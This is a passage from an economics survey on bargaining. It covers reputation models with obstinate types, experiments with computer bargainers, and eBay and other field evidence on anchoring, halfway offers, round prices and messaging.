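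Models with private valuations have so many equilibria because players can interpret an unexpected offer in many ways. That problem doesn't arise here. Obstinate types make their demands regardless of what anyone will infer from those demands, so the demands are never unexpected.

### When obstinate types are rare

As obstinate types become rarer, the race gets longer, and eventually even a small difference in the rates of yielding outweighs any difference in initial reputation. Suppose both players have a discount rate of 0.1 and are equally likely to be obstinate, and player 1 demands 50 while player 2 demands 60. Player 1 then yields at a rate of 0.5 and player 2 at 0.4. If each is obstinate with probability 1 per cent, player 2 yields at the start 60 per cent of the time. If the probability is one in a million, player 2 does so 94 per cent of the time.

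By demanding 50, player 1 can therefore be almost sure of getting 50, and so can player 2. In general, the player with the faster rate gets its demand when obstinate types are very rare. Player 1 is the faster one if

r₂(1 − a₁) > r₁(1 − a₂)

If player 1 demands a share of r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the players' discount rates, player 1 yields at a higher rate than player 2 for every incompatible demand player 2 could make. With discount rates of 3 per cent for player 1 and 7 per cent for player 2, player 1 can secure 70 of 100 units. If player 2 then demands 40 instead of 30, player 1 yields at a rate of 0.21 and player 2 at 0.18.

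This is the split that Rubinstein's model gives when offers are rapid, which depends on the players' patience, and delay also disappears in the limit. But impatience matters here because the players compare what they would lose by trying to outlast each other, rather than by waiting for the next offer as in Rubinstein's game.

A similar result holds when the players can hurt each other while they disagree. As Fanning and Wolitzky recount, Dilip Abreu and David Pearce found in 2007 that the payoffs then approach those of Nash's game with threats. Wolitzky later showed that this depends on obstinate types announcing truthfully how they will behave.

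### What becomes of procedure

In Rubinstein's game, details of the procedure can determine the split even when offers are rapid. Suppose two equally patient players take turns, but after refusing an offer, player 1 takes 3 minutes to make a counteroffer and player 2 takes 7. Player 1 then gets about 70 units, because player 2 has to wait longer to make a counteroffer after each refusal. If both players might be obstinate, this difference has no effect once offers are frequent. It also doesn't matter whether they take turns, speak at once or follow some irregular schedule. Abreu and Gul prove this for any probability of obstinacy, including large ones.

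So some of the procedural advantages in earlier sections depend on both players being known to be flexible. Others remain, because the proof applies only when both players can make frequent offers and the talks have no last round, so it doesn't cover ultimatums, deadlines or procedures in which one side makes all the offers. If there are several obstinate types, the outcome can also depend on who states a demand first, unless such types are very rare.

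The obstinate types must also be completely rigid. Suppose an obstinate player 1 demands 60 but would accept 48. Player 2 can test player 1 by offering 48. A flexible player 1 might refuse, revealing its flexibility, and bargain for 50. What it can then get depends on the procedure again.

The limiting split needs further conditions:

- Offers become frequent first, and only then do obstinate types become rare.
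- The two players' probabilities of being obstinate shrink at the same rate.
- There are enough different obstinate types, including one on each side with a demand close to the patience-based split.

Shinsuke Kambe's variant of the model shows why the second condition matters. The players choose any demands they like, and each then becomes bound to its demand with a known probability. In equilibrium they choose demands that would tie the race, and they agree immediately. If the players are equally patient and their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, player 1 gets 56.5 of the 100 units and player 2 gets 43.5. If player 2's probability is always the square of player 1's, player 1 gets 66.7 units and player 2 gets 33.3, however small the two probabilities are.

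The third condition matters because flexible players can imitate only the types that exist. Suppose every obstinate type demands 60, and the players are equally patient and equally likely to be obstinate. Each then expects to get 40, and they waste 20 units, even if only one player in a million is obstinate. If their discount rates are instead 0.10 and 0.11, the waste shrinks toward zero as obstinate types become rarer, but the division approaches 60:40 rather than the 52.4:47.6 that relative patience alone would give.

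The assumption that a stubborn player's demand is fixed in advance is also questionable. A political leader may know privately that backing down would be ruinous and still choose carefully what to demand. Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, gives the example of Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations. In this model, stubborn players choose their demands but can't retreat from them. When such players are rare, equilibria between two equally placed players can give each anything from nothing to half the total, depending on how much they lose through delay. Abreu and Gul's precise limit therefore depends on the assumption that stubborn players don't choose their demands.

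### Imitating stubborn robots

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory. Two players each made a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. In some sessions a player might face a computer that demanded 20 of the 30 units and never gave in. The players knew how likely they were to face the computer, but not whether they were facing it.

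Demands for 20 became much more common when these computers were present, as the theory predicts. Some players instead asked for only a third of the total, which leaves exactly 20 for the other player. But players made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer. The experiment therefore supports the incentive to imitate the computers much better than it supports the model's numerical predictions.

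Imitating an obstinate player should be less attractive when the other player can leave. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that if a player's outside option is worth more than an obstinate opponent would concede, the player leaves as soon as it hears the obstinate demand. A flexible opponent then gains nothing by making the same demand.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested this with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. The two players in each pair took turns proposing how to divide a sum, which shrank by 10 per cent after each refusal. In some sessions, players had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70 per cent. In some, either player could end the game, and each then received a third of the remaining sum. Without such obstinate types, the model predicts an opening demand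 of 53 per cent, so this outside option should make no difference.

The table leaves out the first three games, the robots' own demands and, for delay, all games against robots.

| Robots present | Players can leave | Opening demands above two thirds | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | about 45% | 1.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 13% | 0.3 |
| No | No | 11% | about 1 |
| No | Yes | 10% | about 0.4 |

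With robots present, the outside option eliminated most imitation and cut delay by four fifths, as predicted. Most pairs agreed at once, on an average demand of 53 per cent.

However, when players could leave, they still lost 11 per cent of the total on average, which was not significantly different from the loss when they couldn't. More than four fifths of the loss came from players leaving, which destroyed a third of the remaining money. Some left even though they had been offered more than a third. Responders who left immediately had faced an average demand of 65 per cent, which would have given them 35 per cent. Dislike of an unequal split probably explains much of this.

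Without robots, the outside option had no detectable effect on aggressive demands. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 per cent of the students were obstinate themselves, which should have given flexible players someone to imitate. This estimate may be too high, because in the games with neither robots nor an outside option, only half of the players who opened by demanding more than two thirds and had a second turn demanded more than two thirds again.

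Another explanation is that the students had no shared idea of how many obstinate players there were or what those players would demand. In the model, everyone knows both, which was true only in the games with robots. The researchers also considered whether robots let players make greedy demands without embarrassment. Telling players after each game whether their opponent had been human changed the share who demanded 70 per cent by less than one percentage point, so embarrassment probably wasn't the main reason.

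The theory therefore predicts behaviour well when the experimenter includes obstinate bargainers and tells participants how common they are. There is less support for the more surprising claim that a slight suspicion that someone is obstinate can shape a whole negotiation.

### Repeated asking prices on eBay

Outside the laboratory, nobody announces how common obstinate bargainers are. Send and Serena (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, looked for them in eBay data collected by Backus and colleagues. They counted sellers as insistent if they answered a buyer's first offer by repeating the asking price. For example, a seller asks $90, the buyer offers $70, and the seller again asks $90.

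Sellers repeated their asking price in only 88,150, or 1.3 per cent, of the 6.7 million negotiations in which they made a counteroffer. The best predictor of whether a seller would do this was whether the same seller had done it in earlier negotiations with other buyers, which fits the idea that some bargainers are inherently obstinate.

But sellers also responded to the size of the buyer's offer. They were most likely to insist after a very low offer or one close to the asking price, and least likely after an offer in between. A completely rigid type would insist after any offer below its price. Send and Serena know of no model that predicts this pattern. They suggest that a very low offer may offend the seller, while one close to the asking price may show that the buyer would pay the full price.

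Sellers who insisted did not get better results. Only 9.6 per cent of their negotiations ended in a sale, compared with 32.3 per cent of the others. If insistence caused the whole difference, an insistent seller would have to gain 3.4 times as much from each sale to do as well with the same buyer. The final prices were not significantly higher, although the comparison included only 790 negotiations with an insistent seller.

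The odds of a sale were 64 per cent lower for sellers who conceded nothing than for those who made even a small concession, of up to a fifth of the gap between the asking price and the buyer's offer. This comparison adjusts for the product category, the seller's experience, the buyer's offer and several other differences. It still can't show that repeating the price drove buyers away, because sellers who did so may have valued the item more or expected another buyer.

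Insistent sellers also had slightly shorter negotiations. In the war of attrition, a buyer who is convinced that the seller will never yield should pay the asking price. Most eBay buyers left instead. Many could presumably find a similar item elsewhere, and Compte and Jehiel's argument implies that bargainers gain little from being obstinate with someone who can leave. Sanktjohanser adds that many eBay negotiations fail after some delay, which is hard to explain if stubborn bargainers are very rare. Private valuations could also cause such failures, and the data don't distinguish sellers who would never have accepted less from those who were only pretending.

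## Opening offers, halfway offers and messages

Many familiar bargaining tactics are not binding. A seller can open with a very high price, propose to meet the buyer halfway or add a friendly note, and still be free to accept anything. In standard models with full information, none of this should affect the split. In the earlier alternating-offers example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, if player 1 opens by demanding 90 units, player 2 refuses and then offers 64.3, the same as after a demand of 80 or 100, so the high demand only delays agreement by one period.

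### Opening offers as anchors

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to give an estimate close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a first offer can act as the anchor in a negotiation. One explanation is that people start from the number and stop adjusting as soon as they reach a plausible figure. Another is that people notice facts that fit the number, so a buyer who sees a house listed at $750,000 notices the oak floors and the large garden.

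*First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome. First offers also strongly predicted the final price. The advantage weakened when the other negotiator focused on information that conflicted with the offer.

Later studies support the second finding better than the first. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The correlation between the first offer and the value of the agreement was 0.62, so first offers statistically accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in agreements. Correcting for journals' bias towards publishing striking results left a correlation of at least 0.37.

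Before correction, negotiators who moved first did better than those who moved second by 0.42 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. The corrected estimates ranged from −0.13 to 0.32, so going first may bring no advantage on average. Among first movers, those who made an ambitious offer did better than those who made a moderate one, by 1.14 standard deviations before correction and by about 0.3 to 0.6 after it.

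These figures exclude failed negotiations, and ambitious openings made failure more likely. Converted to odds in the usual way, the effect that Petrowsky and colleagues report is a rough doubling of the odds of failure. If 10 per cent of negotiations fail after a moderate opening, about 19 per cent would fail after an ambitious one, and the ambitious negotiator would have to gain 11 per cent more from each deal to do equally well on average. Only seven studies measured this effect. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School has warned that people in experiments may be keener to reach agreement than real negotiators, which would make a bold opening look safer than it is.

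Petrowsky and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. A scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million and refused every counteroffer below that price. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers. The opening price accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in buyers' first counteroffers and 32 per cent of the variation in their last. Higher openings also made buyers angrier and more pessimistic about reaching a deal. Because the seller never compromised, the experiment shows how openings affect counteroffers but not what price two real negotiators would have agreed on.

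In a second experiment, people negotiated several issues in the sale of a café, and the opening offer had a smaller effect on counteroffers. Likewise, in the earlier studies, the correlation between first offer and outcome was 0.67 when the parties' interests were directly opposed, but 0.42 when they could trade one issue against another or wanted the same thing on some issues.

### What a first offer reveals

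A first offer can predict the final price even if nobody anchors on it. Suppose a buyer values an object at 100, and two sellers have costs of 20 and 40. If each seller splits the surplus equally with the buyer, the prices are 60 and 70. If each seller also opens 10 above the price it expects, the first offers are 70 and 80. The higher first offer goes with the higher price, but only because both depend on the seller's cost.

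Market data have this problem whenever sellers choose their own asking prices, since a seller with a better product or better alternatives will ask for more and get more. Experiments avoid it by assigning the openings at random. Even then, the recipient may treat the offer as information. In the experiment with the plant, buyers who faced higher openings thought the seller was more powerful, and this partly explained their higher counteroffers. They also reported thinking less about the plant's advantages, whereas the second explanation of anchoring predicts that they would think about them more. Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that the highest openings may have made buyers too angry to dwell on the plant's good points.

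A first offer can also reveal information that the person making it would rather hide. Suppose a buyer would pay 90 and might have opened at 60. If the seller doesn't know this and opens at 50, the buyer can accept at once or bargain down from there. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) reports an advantage to moving second in price negotiations where the parties had unequal information.

### Offers that meet halfway

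When a seller asks $200 and a buyer offers $160, the seller's next offer is often exactly $180. On eBay, Backus and colleagues found that such halfway offers were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than their generosity alone would predict. Buyers and sellers accepted halfway offers more often than slightly more generous ones. Judging by their regressions, someone whose offer wasn't exactly halfway would have had to concede a further 6 to 13 per cent of the gap for the same chance of success.

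Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, looked for the same pattern in seven markets, including a Spanish television show whose contestants haggled with passers-by for answers to quiz questions, and the tariff negotiations at Torquay in 1950 and 1951. The last column of the table compares halfway offers with other offers, after adjusting for the size of the concession and the number of earlier offers.

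| Setting | Share of offers that were halfway (%) | Average acceptance rate (%) | Extra acceptance for halfway offers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, between businesses | 18 | 38 | 12.0 |
| Insurance injury claims | 4 | 34 | 21.9 |
| Television show | 14 | 26 | 15.1 |
| Auto rickshaw rides in Jaipur | 19 | 20 | 5.7 |
| Houses in Colorado | 8 | 73 | 15.8 |
| Trade tariffs | 17 | 7 | 6.8 |
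| eBay | 12 | 20 | 8.5 |

The differences for rickshaws and houses were not statistically significant, and the housing data cover only 176 negotiations. In most of these markets, reasonable people may both make halfway offers and attract reasonable opponents, so the table doesn't prove that offers do better because they are halfway. The rickshaw study is a partial check because some passengers were surveyors following a script. Their halfway offers also tended to do better, but whether an offer was halfway still depended on what the driver had just asked.

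The midpoint between two offers may not divide the surplus equally. If the seller in the first example would accept $100 and the buyer would pay $190, an equal division would set the price at $145, but the midpoint between the $160 and $200 offers is $180. Keniston and colleagues explain why $180 might still seem fair. The buyer's refusal of $200 suggests that it values the item at less than that, since a buyer with a lower value would always refuse $200 and one with a higher value might have accepted. The seller's refusal of $160 similarly suggests a cost above $160. As far as either can tell from the refusals alone, the surplus could be the whole gap between the two offers, and $180 divides that gap equally.

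They also prove that halfway offers can be an equilibrium when both valuations are private, but so can many other patterns, so the theory doesn't predict them. A shared custom seems a more likely explanation. On eBay, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to make a halfway offer if their opponent had just made one, and some users made them much more often than others. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) adds that halfway offers are less likely to make the other side leave. The evidence is therefore mainly about whether people agree. Halfway offers affect the split only through the two offers that define the midpoint.

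### Whether an extreme opening pays

If the other side always met halfway, a player would gain by opening with a more extreme demand. Suppose player 1 opens by demanding 80 of 100 units, and player 2 offers 40 in reply. If player 1 proposes the midpoint and player 2 accepts, player 1 gets 60. If player 1 had demanded 100 and received the same offer, the midpoint would have been 70, so each unit added to the opening demand gives player 1 another half unit.

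Player 2 might instead respond with its own halfway offer. If they continue this way, player 1 concedes half of the original gap, player 2 a quarter, player 1 an eighth, and so on. Player 1's concessions add up to two thirds of the gap, so it ends up with a third of its opening offer plus two thirds of player 2's reply.

| Player 1 demands | Player 2 first offers player 1 | Player 1 gets if player 2 accepts the first midpoint | Player 1 gets if both keep halving the gap |
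|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 46.7 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 53.3 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |

Player 2 can be just as extreme, as the last row shows, which limits the tactic. An outrageous demand may also end the talks. If an opening of 80 always led to a deal at 60, an opening of 100 would be worth making only if it led to a deal at 70 at least 86 per cent of the time.

People also meet halfway less often when the offers are very far apart. In each of the six markets where Keniston and colleagues could check, halfway offers were less common when the buyer's first offer was a very small fraction of the seller's. For rickshaws, houses and the television show, halfway offers were most common when the lower offer was between 60 and 90 per cent of the higher one. Injured people who claim on insurance often open with an exorbitant demand, and insurers seldom reply with half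 of it, which might well be more than a court would award.

### Concessions that answer concessions

Backus and Tadelis describe another habit of eBay users, which they call "reciprocal gradualism". Bargainers move towards each other in steps, and when one makes a larger concession, the other tends to do the same.

Standard models have trouble explaining this. With full information, there should be no steps. In the reputation models of the previous section, a player who offers a small compromise reveals that it is flexible and then gives in almost completely. When a seller screens buyers by lowering the price, the price falls because time has passed, not because the buyer has been generous.

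A seller who doesn't match the buyer's concessions often loses the sale. When a seller accepted a buyer's second offer, the seller had typically cut an asking price of about $120 by $13, and the buyer had raised an offer of $75 by $12. When the seller rejected the second offer and the talks ended, the seller had cut the price by only $6 on average, while the buyer had gone up by $14. The failed negotiations also involved more expensive items, with asking prices of about $200, and a wider gap between the first two offers. The sellers in these negotiations may have had less to gain from a deal.

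For used goods, buyers with twice as much bargaining experience paid roughly 1.3 percentage points less, relative to the item's usual price. Experienced buyers and sellers generally conceded less, and their opponents conceded slightly more. Practice may have taught them to pace their concessions, but people who were good at bargaining from the start may also have bargained more often.

### Round asking prices

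Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. Asking $200 rather than $198 comes close, since the amounts are nearly the same. Yet Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) found in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* that eBay items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower than items at nearby prices. Backus and Tadelis's later summary gives the gap as 8 to 12 percentage points. The items with round prices were also 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell.

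Psychologists had seen the lower offers as proof that round numbers are a mistake. The extra sales suggest that some sellers use them on purpose, to show that they would take less in order to sell. Suppose a precise price leads to a sale at 80 units with a probability of 20 per cent, and a round one to a sale at 72 with a probability of 24 per cent. A seller who values the item at c expects to gain

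precise: 0.20 × (80 − c)

round: 0.24 × (72 − c)

A seller whose value for the item, c, is 32 does equally well with either price. Sellers who value it less do better with the round price, and those who value it more do better with the precise price. Neither type gains by copying the other, so buyers can reliably infer from the price whether the seller's value is below or above 32.

The sellers' behaviour fits this account. Those with round prices were more likely to accept an offer of a given size, and buyers were more likely to click on their listings. In a March 2016 draft of the paper, Backus, Blake and Tadelis also addressed the possibility that round-priced items are worse in some way that only buyers can see. When American buyers see a British listing, eBay converts the price into dollars, so a round price in pounds looks precise to them. The researchers compared how American and British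 buyers responded to such listings and concluded that the roundness itself affects buyers.

The same draft reports that houses in Illinois sold for less when the asking price was round than when it was a nearby precise number. A round price appears to raise the chance of a deal but lower the seller's share, so a seller who switched to precise prices wouldn't necessarily earn more.

### Messages on eBay Germany

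On 23 May 2016, eBay began letting buyers and sellers on its German website attach messages of up to 250 characters to their offers. The change did not apply to the mobile app, so buyers who used the app could neither send nor read messages.

Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, used the app's users as a comparison group in a study of 3.3 million negotiations from the four weeks on either side of the change. The success rate rose by 0.42 percentage points more among desktop buyers than among mobile buyers. Only about 6 per cent of the desktop negotiations included a message. If the whole difference came from those, a message raised the chance of a deal by 7.7 percentage points.

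Without messages, about 56 per cent of negotiations failed, so a drop of 7.7 points means 14 per cent fewer failures. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12 points. It also applies only to people who chose to write, usually about more expensive items. But some negotiations failed because no price would have suited both sides, and no message could have saved those. Some users may also have used messages to arrange a sale outside eBay and avoid its fees, which would appear as a failure in the data.

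The effect grew over the four weeks. Sellers, many of whom bargained repeatedly, gradually settled on similar messages, but buyers did not. Messages that resembled those of experienced sellers were more likely to lead to a deal. Backus and Tadelis describe the experienced sellers as polite but less effusive, and tending to mention fees that a buyer might not expect.

These results concern how likely the parties are to reach a deal. Both presumably gain from an agreement they would otherwise have missed, but the lower failure rate doesn't show who gained more.

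Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that rational players with private valuations can exchange informative messages before they bargain, but that this doesn't raise the limit Myerson and Satterthwaite found on what they can achieve. People in a 2002 experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues nevertheless beat that limit when they could write to each other. They made some of the deals with small gains that people missed without messages, when they traded much as Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium predicts. This may be because people dislike lying, and so reveal more about their valuations than purely self-interested bargainers would.
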